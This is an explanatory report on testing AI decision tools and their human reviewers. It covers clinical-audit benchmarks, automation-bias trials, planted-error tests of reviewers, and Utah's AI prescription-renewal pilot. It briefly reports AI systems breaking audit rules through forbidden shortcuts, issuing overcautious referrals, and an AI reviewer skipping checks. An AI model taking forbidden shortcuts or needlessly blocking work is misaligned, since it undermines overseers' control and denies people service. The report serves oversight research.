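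The insurer should fix the number of claims in advance rather than keep adding claims until the bound passes 95%, because each additional look at the results gives a rule that isn't good enough another chance to pass by luck. Under READY, an organisation also can't adjust a failed rule and test it again on the same cases.

One way Chatrath and colleagues deal with chance is to require a rule to beat the target by five percentage points on the development cases before they test it. They tried 31 targets on each of 16 systems, 496 combinations in all. With this margin, 95% of the chosen rules qualified, compared with 46% without it. The invented insurer can't use the same margin because it would raise its 95% target to 100%, which no rule will reach, so it has to collect more cases instead.

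### The clinical-audit study

*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the 750 cases used in the READY study. Clinicians wrote 25 types of audit question, which the researchers applied to anonymised records of real patients. A system can answer yes or no, or say that the record lacks the necessary data or that the case is medically ambiguous. Several AI models together determined which answers counted as correct, and clinicians checked only a subset. The accuracy figures may be somewhat too high if the tested systems make the same mistakes as those models.

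The table shows seven of the 16 systems at a target of 76%, assuming reviewers succeed on 90% of cases. Accuracy comes from the 375 development cases and the other columns from the 375 test cases.

| System | Accuracy alone | Cases sent to review | Estimated reliability with review | Lower bound | Break-even reviewer success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 21.3% | 84.3% | 81.1% | 66.1% |
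| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 22.4% | 83.9% | 80.7% | 69.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 69.9% | 41.6% | 79.6% | 76.4% | 89.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 76.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | None is enough |

GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 are almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more review because its confidence scores were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. *Introducing READY* (Xue, Chatrath and Zhu) presents this as a case of identical benchmark scores having "opposite deployment verdicts", which is an overstatement because both systems qualified. The difference in workload does seem real. On the test cases, Sonnet 5 reached an estimated reliability of 85% with 29.6% of cases reviewed, while GPT-5.4 needed 59.2%.

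A system whose confidence ranks its answers better can still need more review at a particular target. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were both right on 66.4% of the development cases, and Qwen's confidence ranked its answers better. Yet Qwen needed review on 61.9% of cases and MiniMax on only 33.9%. A threshold can only separate confidence values that a system gives, and Qwen's nearest usable threshold had an estimated reliability of 87.4%, well above the target. The problem was worse for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had no usable threshold that met the target plus the margin and so qualified only by sending every case to a person. An organisation should compare tools at several targets before concluding that one needs less review.

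GLM-5.2 failed for the same reason as the invented insurer's rule. Its estimated reliability was just above the target, but the lower bound on that estimate was below the target. Better reviewers couldn't have made it pass, because they saw only 10.9% of the cases.

The five-point margin can also require a lot of unnecessary review. At a target of 85%, every system had to send more than 90% of its cases to people, because the margin raised the requirement to 90%, the most that reviewers were assumed to achieve. Sonnet 5's rule for a target of 80% sent only 41.6% of cases to review, and its lower bound was 85.6%, already above the 85% target.

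Chatrath and colleagues also tested a form of review by type, in which a person reviewed every "lacks data" and "ambiguous" answer and a confidence threshold determined which of the rest to review. This needed slightly less review on average than the threshold alone (48.9% of cases compared with 53.0%), although they had expected it to waste reviewers' time. It needed less because the systems were right on only 49.3% of the uncertain answers, compared with 75.7% of their yes or no answers. An organisation that used answer type and confidence freely would probably do better than with either alone. But reviewing uncertain answers can't catch a system that should have been uncertain and wasn't, and in CliniCARE-Bench all 16 systems made that mistake at a higher rate than the reverse.

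The amount of review needed also depends heavily on how success is defined. In 21.9% of all runs, the system broke a rule of the audit, such as taking a forbidden shortcut, and some of these runs still ended in the right answer. When Chatrath and colleagues counted every rule-breaking run as a failure, the average review rate across all targets rose from 53.0% to 69.8%. At the 76% target, Sonnet 5 then needed 41.6% review and GPT-5.4 needed 46.9%. The researchers call both systems undeployable under this stricter definition, but both qualify in the paper's results.

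### The assumed reviewer

No clinician reviewed the cases that the READY study sent to review. Chatrath and colleagues make clear that the 90% success rate for reviewers is an assumption, and the amount of review depends heavily on it. If reviewers succeed on only 80% of cases, the average share of cases sent to review across all targets rises from 53.0% to 76.3%, and 311 of the 496 rules send every case to a person. If reviewers never make a mistake, the average share falls to 38.9%.

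The assumption also makes the lower bounds look more certain than they are, because the calculation treats the reviewers' success rate as known exactly. This is why Gemini 3.1 Pro, which has every case reviewed, has both an estimate and a lower bound of 90.0%. An organisation that has measured its reviewers on a limited number of cases should use the lower bound of that measurement instead of the average.

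If the 90% figure is right, clinicians reviewing every case would also be more reliable than any of the tested combinations, because the accepted cases were right less than 90% of the time at every level of coverage. Each step towards automation therefore saved work but lowered reliability. A target of 76% allows almost one audit in four to be wrong, which is fine for demonstrating a method, but few hospitals should accept it for audits that affect patients' care.

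A more basic problem is that a review threshold gives people the hard cases. Chatrath and colleagues note that reviewers' success rate may therefore change with the threshold, although their study uses one rate throughout. The invented insurer also used one rate when it assumed that its adjusters would be right on 94% of the claims they reviewed. They are right on 94% of all claims, but suppose they are right on 97% of those in the high band. Their accuracy on the rest, which are the claims they would review, is then only 89.5%. This lowers *R* from 95.9% to 94.1%, so the rule misses its target.

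The insurer can check this without another trial by counting how often the adjusters were right on the 240 low- and middle-band claims. Adjusters decided all 600 original claims without the tool, and the senior adjusters know the right answers. The adjusters' accuracy may change once they can see the recommendations, so the insurer also has to measure it in actual reviews.

### Unequal harms behind one average

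A rule can meet its overall target while being much less reliable for some people. In the invented example, an overall reliability of 95.9% could come from 97.5% for houses and 89.5% for apartments. Apartment owners would then get a wrong decision about four times as often as house owners. The insurer could set a separate threshold for apartments, or review all apartment claims until the tool improves.

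The overall figure also combines different kinds of error, so the insurer should test the rule against its separate limit of 40 wrongful delays per 1,000 claims before accepting it.

READY also allows a limit on severe harm, which the clinical-audit study didn't use. The limit can apply to conditional value at risk, the average harm in the worst cases, such as the worst 1%. Suppose two rules each make 50 errors in 1,000 cases. Under the first, every error costs $500. Under the second, 49 errors cost $100 each and one costs $20,100. Both rules' errors cost $25,000 in total, but the average harm in the worst ten cases is $500 under the first and $2,100 under the second.

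Such a limit depends on very few cases. In a test of 375 cases, the worst 1% is about four, so one unusual case can change the result completely. Chatrath and colleagues recommend reporting how many cases the estimate depends on and withholding approval if there are too few. Most organisations will never have enough cases to estimate harms that are both rare and severe, so they will have to keep reviewing the types of case where those harms could occur, even when the tool's record looks excellent.

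## Checking that reviewers catch the tool's errors

Sending doubtful cases to people only helps if they correct enough of the errors they receive. The invented insurer's adjusters have to correct at least 42 of the 62 errors in their 240 claims, or 68%, for the insurer to reach its 95% target. In a 2025 experiment, doctors who checked AI-drafted messages caught only about a third of the faulty ones. If the adjusters did no better, they would correct about 21 errors, and the insurer would decide 91.5% of all claims correctly, compared with the 94% its adjusters get right without the tool.

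An organisation therefore has to test its reviewers as carefully as it tested the tool. *VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for AI agents in drug development. It treats human review as one of the system's controls and validates it with the rest of the workflow. It also assesses a use's risk before counting any protection from review, so a company can't call a dangerous use safe just because someone will look at the output.

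### Experiments with flawed AI advice

Biro and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment with the AI-drafted messages. Twenty primary care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area reviewed draft replies to 18 simulated patient messages and could edit each draft before sending it. Four drafts contained serious errors. One had a drug name wrong, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and one missed urgent signs of a blood clot. The fourth mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

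PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* found that at least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each of the four errors in the AI-generated drafts. The average doctor missed two thirds of the errors, and only one corrected all four. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts unedited, and 90% said they trusted the AI's performance.

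No comparison group wrote replies without drafts, so the experiment doesn't show whether the drafts made the replies worse overall. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in live pilots used few AI drafts and had to edit nearly all of them before sending. That is somewhat reassuring, but the figures from Biro and colleagues imply that, for each faulty draft, at least a fifth of the doctors edited it and left the error in.

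*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol for a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan that had a comparison group. The 44 doctors had all completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. Half of the doctors got the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

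In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the doctors with the original advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, with a plausible range of 8 to 20. These averages include the three cases with unaltered advice. If the errors affected scores only on the other three, the gap on those cases was about twice as large.

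NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the doctors in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT. Every doctor in the trial had access to some AI advice, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice made them less accurate than they were with no AI advice.

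Reviewers can also judge a case correctly and then follow the tool's error anyway. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists read breast images alongside an erroneous AI estimate of cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases they had categorised correctly, they changed the patient's management to follow the AI. A test of reviewers should therefore score the action they finally take in each case.

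Older work found automation bias among specialists. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested categories that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell significantly at every level of experience, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's data protection authority.

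A later study of brain scans suggests that experience may protect some reviewers from being misled by the AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulges in arteries. When the AI marked a harmless feature as a bulge, inexperienced readers rated the scan as normal in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI. Nine readers are too few to justify exempting senior staff from testing.

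### Why reviewers miss errors

A recommendation gives the reviewer an answer before they look for one, and people who already have a plausible answer tend to search less for evidence against it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also cites research in which people deferred to AI more when its output was harder to check. An adjuster can quickly compare an amount with a repair estimate, but checking whether a leak was gradual or sudden may take an hour.

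In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers overturned a wrong first opinion more readily when it came from an AI than from a person. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI (80.8% versus 85.0%) because the AI raised more false alarms.

Rare errors make attention harder to sustain. Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors in their study may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. They used only one error rate, so they couldn't test this explanation.

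Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, offers a simple model in which a reviewer has reason to stop checking. Suppose that a share *q* of the outputs is wrong and that an error, if there is one, takes κ minutes to find on average. The first minute of checking then finds an error with a probability of about *q*/κ. Finding it saves *c* − *R* minutes, where *c* is the cost of an error that gets through and *R* is the cost of repairing it now. Checking is worth starting only if the expected saving is more than the minute it takes:

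*q* > κ / (*c* − *R*)

In Lijo's example, an error takes five minutes to find and ten to repair, and loses people 600 minutes if it gets through. Checking is then worthwhile if the tool is wrong more than about 0.85% of the time. If the reviewer loses only 60 of those 600 minutes and a customer loses the rest, the reviewer's break-even point rises to 10%, and a reviewer who considered only their own time wouldn't check a tool that is wrong on one case in 20. Few people do this calculation, but a clerk whose manager counts only completed cases has much the same incentive to skip the check.

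Lijo tested part of the model on an AI reviewer that checked figures in business briefs. When he gave it an error rate for the drafts that was a tenth of the true rate, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. People may respond less strongly, but the experiment suggests that an organisation should be careful about telling reviewers how good a tool is, especially if the estimate comes from a vendor.

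Reviewers may also lose the skill they need to disagree with the tool. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a study of doctors who look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found adenomas 28.4% of the time before their clinics began using AI routinely and 22.4% of the time afterwards. This was a before-and-after comparison, so different patients or heavier workloads could explain some of the fall. But a decline like this would be serious, because reviewers are there to catch the tool's errors. The invented insurer should keep measuring how well its adjusters decide without the tool, because the 94% from before the launch may not last.

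Some reviewers see the error but can't safely act on it. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm that sorted jobseekers into three groups with different levels of support. Officially, advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides, according to the EDPS.

Even where reviewers are allowed to override the tool, doing so can be more work than agreeing with it. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who considers a thyroid lump benign although an AI tool flags it as suspicious. To override the tool, the doctor has to document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not taking a biopsy, and may be in trouble if the tool turns out to be right. An organisation can reduce this imbalance by asking for the same amount of paperwork whether the reviewer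 agrees or disagrees with the tool.

Authority also doesn't help much if reviewers share the organisation's blind spots. The EDPS describes an experiment with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending, some of whom saw recommendations from a fair or an unfair AI system. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

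### Whether required review protects anyone

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight can make things worse. People often can't do the checking these rules require. The rules still make the tool look safe, so an agency can adopt a flawed algorithm that it might otherwise have had to fix or abandon.

*The Lancet: Who's really in the loop?* (Pakenham-Walsh, 2026) summarises a similar argument about healthcare that Abulibdeh and colleagues published in June 2026. They call human review more "symbolic reassurance" than protection, partly because clinicians lack the time and freedom to question AI output. They also argue that a single reviewer can't see some harms at all. This seems right, since an adjuster who reviews one claim at a time can't notice that the tool treats apartment owners worse than house owners. Abulibdeh and colleagues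 want communities to have the power to suspend harmful systems, and they want institutions, rather than individual clinicians, to carry more of the liability.

Australia's Robodebt scheme is an example of symbolic review. From 2016 to 2019, software compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and generated debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but the EDPS reports that many processed them without proper review because their targets rewarded volume.

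The main reply is that results depend on how people and the tool work together. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever was better by itself. The shortfall was fairly small, at 0.23 standard deviations.

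The result depended on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. In one experiment on recognising birds, people got 81% right, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people got 55% right, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at the task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This is encouraging for the invented insurer, whose adjusters are more accurate than its tool, but a hospital can't assume that its staff will improve on the results of a tool that outperforms them.

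These experiments may also underestimate what experienced reviewers can do. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same studies in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. Participants typically worked through about 30 cases in one session without learning whether they were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with this feedback, and results tended to be better in those conditions. But no study varied feedback within a single experiment, so the difference may have another cause.

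Good results also come from outside short experiments. Sánchez describes MASAI, a Swedish trial of 105,934 women that compared AI-supported reading of mammograms with standard reading by two radiologists. With AI support, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, and their reading workload fell by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common (1.55 per 1,000 versus 1.76). The trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a trial in which cardiologists found clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of a language model's responses. They usually identified these problems, and they made fewer errors overall with the model than without it.

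These results show that review can work, but they don't justify a rule that merely requires a person to be present. Robodebt could have satisfied such a rule. A more useful rule would require the organisation to measure how many errors its reviewers catch and to publish the result.

### A test with known errors

The organisation can find out by mixing outputs that it knows to be wrong into the reviewers' normal queue:

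1. Collect errors that the tool has really made, for example in its silent trial, and add realistic versions of rare, severe ones.
2. Put them among ordinary outputs in the same format. Reviewers should know that such tests take place, but not which cases are tests.
3. Make sure that no planted error can take effect. The payment system, for example, can block test claims whatever the adjuster decides.
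4. Record the reviewer's final decision and the time spent on each case.
5. Give some cases to two reviewers separately, and some to reviewers who must decide before they see the tool's output.

The errors chosen for a test can largely determine how well reviewers do. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), most of the AI systems reviewing scientific papers caught blatant errors more often than subtle ones. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, and the seven errors that no system caught were all omissions. People may also find omissions hard to catch. In the experiment by Biro and colleagues, 15 of the 20 doctors failed to flag the missing diagnosis in the child with diabetes. A test of only obvious wrong numbers would therefore overstate how well reviewers protect people from the tool's errors.

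Planted errors should also be fairly rare, because reviewers who keep finding errors may become more careful than usual. In the Pakistani trial, half of one group's recommendations were flawed, far more than most tools would produce in use. An office that reviews 500 cases a day could plant ten errors a day, or 2% of its cases, and have 60 results after six days.

Suppose the adjusters in the example catch and correct 48 of 60 planted errors, or 80%. By an exact calculation, the one-sided 95% lower bound on their true rate is about 70%, just above the 68% they need. If they catch and correct 45, the lower bound is about 64%, and the insurer can't yet rely on them.

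Catching errors isn't enough if reviewers also spoil correct outputs. Let *t* be the share of reviewed outputs that are right, *k* the share of errors that reviewers correct and *s* the share of right outputs that they wrongly change. The reviewer success rate is

*h* = *t* × (1 − *s*) + (1 − *t*) × *k*

If the invented adjusters wrongly change five of the 178 reviewed claims that the tool got right, they must correct 47 errors instead of 42, raising the required share from 68% to 76%. Distrusting a tool too much can reduce accuracy. Sánchez cites a trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and doctors without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

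Agreement between reviewers needs some care, because two people who approve nearly everything will nearly always agree. If each accepts a random 95% of cases, they will agree on 90.5% of them by chance (0.95² + 0.05²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how much two reviewers agree beyond what chance would produce. It is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Two reviewers can agree on 95% of cases and still have a kappa of only about 0.47. Low agreement suggests that the instructions are unclear or that some reviewers are much stricter than others. High agreement doesn't prove that the reviewers are right, because both may miss the same errors.

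An organisation can check how the tool affects people's judgement by comparing reviewers who decide before seeing its output with reviewers who see it first. If the first group gets 90% of the test cases right and the second gets only 80%, the output is making reviewers less accurate. The organisation should assign cases to the two groups at random, or one group may get easier ones.

Finally, the organisation should weigh the time saved against the extra errors missed. Suppose a tool saves 18 minutes per case but lets three extra errors through in every 100 cases. Lijo calculates that it then saves 600 minutes for each extra error. It is therefore worth using only if an error takes less than ten hours to put right. If an error injures somebody, no amount of saved time may be enough to justify using the tool.

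### What a low override rate means

An override is a reviewer's decision to depart from the tool's output. Managers can easily count overrides, and a low rate looks like good news. But two very different offices can have the same rate:

| Per 1,000 outputs | Good tool, attentive reviewers | Poor tool, inattentive reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 20 | 100 |
| Share of errors caught | 100% | 20% |
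| Overrides | 20 | 20 |
| Errors that get through | 0 | 80 |

An organisation can tell these offices apart by planting errors and measuring the share that reviewers catch. If reviewers rarely change a correct output, the tool's error rate is roughly the override rate divided by that share. An override rate of 2% implies an error rate of 2% if reviewers catch every error, but 10% if they catch one in five. This estimate assumes that planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones, so the organisation should also have experts regrade some accepted outputs.

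A high override rate is just as ambiguous. The second readers overturned almost half of the discharges recommended by DERM, the skin cancer tool. They may have been correcting its errors or just being cautious, and the number of overrides alone can't show which.

The count of the tool's errors must exclude the planted ones. Otherwise, if reviewers correct eight of ten planted errors a day, those eight corrections would make the tool seem to have got worse.

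### How much review people can do

If a tool produces 500 cases a day and each takes six minutes to review, the office needs 50 hours of review every day. A person who can spend six hours a day on careful review gets through 60 cases, so the office needs nine reviewers, plus cover for illness and holidays. If it has only four, they have less than three minutes per case.

Lijo's model roughly estimates the chance of finding an error within *V* minutes as 1 − *e*^(−*V*/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find it. If κ is five minutes, six minutes of checking finds 70% of errors and 2.9 minutes finds only 44%.

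Suppose that 60 of the 500 daily outputs are wrong, the same 12% as in the invented insurer's trial. Four reviewers who rush through all 500 would find about 26 of the errors. They could instead review only the 40% of cases with the lowest confidence, which contained 86% of the errors in that trial. They would then have about seven minutes for each of the 200 cases and find about 39 errors, nearly as many as the 42 a full team would find by reviewing all 500 cases for six minutes each.

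This crude model assumes that errors with low confidence are no harder to find than others, which may well be wrong. An office can replace the assumed five minutes with its own figure by recording how long reviewers take to find planted errors.

The calculation should also cover busy days, such as those after a storm. The insurer in this invented example should decide beforehand which claims will wait. Otherwise, reviewers will probably spend less time on each claim as the queue grows, even though nobody decided they should.

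### Which remedies have evidence

Giving each reviewer fewer cases is probably the best place to start. None of the studies above tested this separately, but in MASAI radiologists found more cancers with much less reading. A confidence threshold also makes errors more common in the queue, which may help reviewers stay alert. In the invented trial, it raises the share of reviewed outputs that are wrong from 12% to 26%.

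A newer randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, directly supports giving reviewers a second opinion on the AI's advice. It gave 72 doctors six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a rating and a traffic light based on the average judgement of three other kinds of language model. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. The trial can't separate the effect of the accuracy figure from that of the traffic light. The doctors may also have done better because the other models identified the errors for them, and reviewers could come to trust a green light too much.

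Having reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer has a weaker record than one might expect. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists classified mammograms and then reconsidered them with AI. Their agreement with experts rose only from 46.6% to 47.6%. They changed their classification in 216 readings, and in about a third of those they said it was because they trusted the AI over their own judgement. The study had no group that saw the AI's answer from the start, so deciding first may still have prevented some errors. Deciding first also removes most of the time saving, so it is better suited to high-stakes cases and to a small comparison group.

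Whether more evidence helps reviewers depends on what they are shown, and an explanation of the tool's reasoning often does little. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from explanations on average. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors who had received a misleading answer did no better after they saw the model's reasoning. The EDPS describes an experiment with 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, in which wrong recommendations with simple explanations made the clinicians less accurate.

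The original evidence may be more useful than an explanation, because it lets the reviewer check the claim. If the hypothetical tool recommends payment because the policy covers burst pipes, it can show the adjuster the relevant policy clause beside the photograph of the pipe. In Lijo's model, anything that makes errors quicker to find reduces both missed errors and total time. This is a prediction, which the organisation can test by planting errors in both versions of the screen.

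Training alone is not enough, since all the doctors in the Pakistani trial had received 20 hours of it. The training may still have helped, as the trial had no untrained group for comparison. Feedback looks more promising. In the reanalysis by Berger and colleagues, explanations were associated with worse results when people got no feedback, but with better results when people learned the right answer after each case. An organisation that plants errors already knows the right answers, so it can tell reviewers soon afterwards which errors they missed and why.

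Requiring written reasons and rotating reviewers between tasks might help, but none of these trials tested either. Having to write a reason might make reviewers look at a case again, or they might just reuse a stock sentence. If only overrides require a reason, the rule will probably discourage disagreement. Rotation could reduce fatigue, and could help reviewers keep their skills if they spend some of their time deciding cases without the tool. Both measures are easy enough to test on half the team, with the same planted errors given to both halves.

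## Reducing and restoring review as evidence accumulates

An organisation that has tested both its tool and its reviewers can start to reduce review, usually through a staged release. At first, people check every output before it takes effect. If the results are good enough, outputs take effect straight away and people check all of them soon afterwards. Later, people check only a random sample.

The middle stage is useful because it speeds up the service while reviewers still see every case when the tool first acts alone. Managers may want to skip it, because it takes as much reviewing time as the first stage and no longer stops errors before they take effect. It works best when errors can still be corrected after the short delay before review. For example, a doctor who spots a wrongly renewed prescription the same evening can phone the patient.

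Before the first stage starts, the organisation should write down its conditions for reducing and restoring review. It might reduce review only after a minimum number of reviewed cases, with no severe errors and a lower confidence bound on reliability above its target. It might restore full review if the error rate reaches a set level. Without such conditions, review will tend to shrink, because the monthly budget shows reviewers' wages but not the errors they would have caught.

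### An AI system that renews prescriptions in Utah

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily suspend a state rule so that a company can try an AI product under supervision. In October 2025 it signed an agreement to do this with Doctronic, which runs an AI health assistant and sells video visits with doctors. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), officials called the programme the first state-approved one in the US to let an AI system legally take part in decisions about prescription renewals.

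The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which is the signed contract despite its title. The system may renew a medicine for 30, 60 or 90 days if a clinician has already prescribed it, but it may not start a treatment or change a dose. The original list had about 190 common medicines for conditions such as high blood pressure, asthma and depression, and excluded controlled substances, injections and short courses of antibiotics. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician in person or by video.

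A patient proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the medicine's label. The system compares the label with an electronic record of the patient's prescriptions. The patient then answers questions about whether the medicine still works, side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and overdue tests. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the system recommends renewal. If the case is complicated or the information conflicts, it passes the request to a doctor. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can also send it to a doctor.

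The contract has three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Under the signed contract, phase one covered 250 patients in total, doctors review every renewal for the next 1,000 patients in phase two, and they begin reviewing only a sample in phase three. Some published accounts differ from the contract. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* and the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* both put the first phase at 250 renewals for each class of drug. Dinsmore's article and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* both have doctors sampling about 10% of renewals after the first phase.

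The state has since changed the first rule. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and only with the office's approval. The office lists no change to the review of all cases in phase two.

The new rule is a clear improvement. If 250 prescriptions were spread evenly over 190 medicines, doctors would see most medicines only once or twice. The contract's drug list has at least nine classes, such as cardiovascular and mental health. If these are the groups, doctors will have reviewed at least 2,250 prescriptions by the time every group has advanced. But a group's 250 prescriptions could still be mostly for one or two popular drugs. One patient may also account for several prescriptions, as with the repeated kidney scans in Toronto, which makes the evidence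 weaker than it looks.

Doctronic was still in phase one in October 2026. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says that a doctor approves every renewal the system recommends. The agreement's first term ran to October 2026, and the office must decide again to extend it.

### Results from the first five months

In May 2026 the state published figures for the pilot's first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review each of those recommendations agreed 91% of the time. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two doctors agreed with the system on 97% of its recommendations.

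The system passed the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor. Doctors considered 69% of these referrals appropriate and the other 31% overcautious. For every 1,000 requests, the percentages work out like this:

| What the system did | What the doctors concluded | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | First doctor agreed | 655 |
| Recommended renewal | Only the second doctor agreed | 43 |
| Recommended renewal | Neither doctor agreed | 22 |
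| Passed the case to a doctor | Referral was appropriate | 193 |
| Passed the case to a doctor | Referral was overcautious | 87 |

Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small, but neither it nor TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the number of cases. That number determines how precise the agreement rate is. If the doctors had reviewed 100 recommendations, an observed rate of 91% would be compatible with a true rate between about 84% and 96%. With 1,000 recommendations, the range would be about 89% to 93%.

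The 97% figure also favors the system because the second doctor looked only at cases where the first had hesitated. The second opinion could therefore raise the agreement rate but never lower it. A fairer test would have the second doctor also check some of the renewals that the first approved. If the second doctor had questioned 5% of those, both doctors would have approved about 86% of the system's recommendations.

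The contract lists what Doctronic must measure in phase one, including its agreement with doctors, but sets no pass mark. The state did set pass marks for Legion Health, which has a similar pilot for psychiatric medicines. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion needs more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. Doctronic's figures of 91% and 97% would both fall short. Legion has a narrower list of drugs and may count agreement differently, so this doesn't prove that Doctronic's system is worse, but it does make the missing pass mark harder to defend.

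Even Legion's first threshold is not very demanding statistically. A system can pass with four disagreements in 250 requests, and its true agreement rate could still be only about 96%.

### Why the doctors' agreement is limited evidence

The doctors who reviewed the renewals work with Doctronic, which has an interest in the result. Even if they are fair, they might agree with the system too readily because they see its recommendation before they decide. The state has begun an independent review, which should help with the conflict of interest. It will help with the tendency to agree only if some of the new reviewers decide without seeing the system's recommendation.

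A more serious limit is that the doctors judge whether a renewal is appropriate based on the information the system has gathered. If a patient forgets to mention a new kidney problem and the system doesn't find it, the doctor may agree with a renewal that is wrong.

In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy examined the gap between pharmacy records and full health records. A pharmacy record lists which medicines a patient has collected. A full health record may also contain blood test results, new diagnoses and a note that another doctor has stopped the drug. The office argued that many renewals already happen without a full record, for example when a pharmacist gives an emergency supply or a telehealth doctor sees a new patient. But it conceded that missing records matter most for chronic illness, which is what the pilot covers. It recommended that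 Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video visit, and note their reasons if they decline, but not require either for renewal.

*Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical licensing board, reports that doctors agreed with the system about as often as they agreed with each other. That is a sensible comparison, since even good doctors don't agree on everything. But two doctors who read the same incomplete file can make the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't prove they are right.

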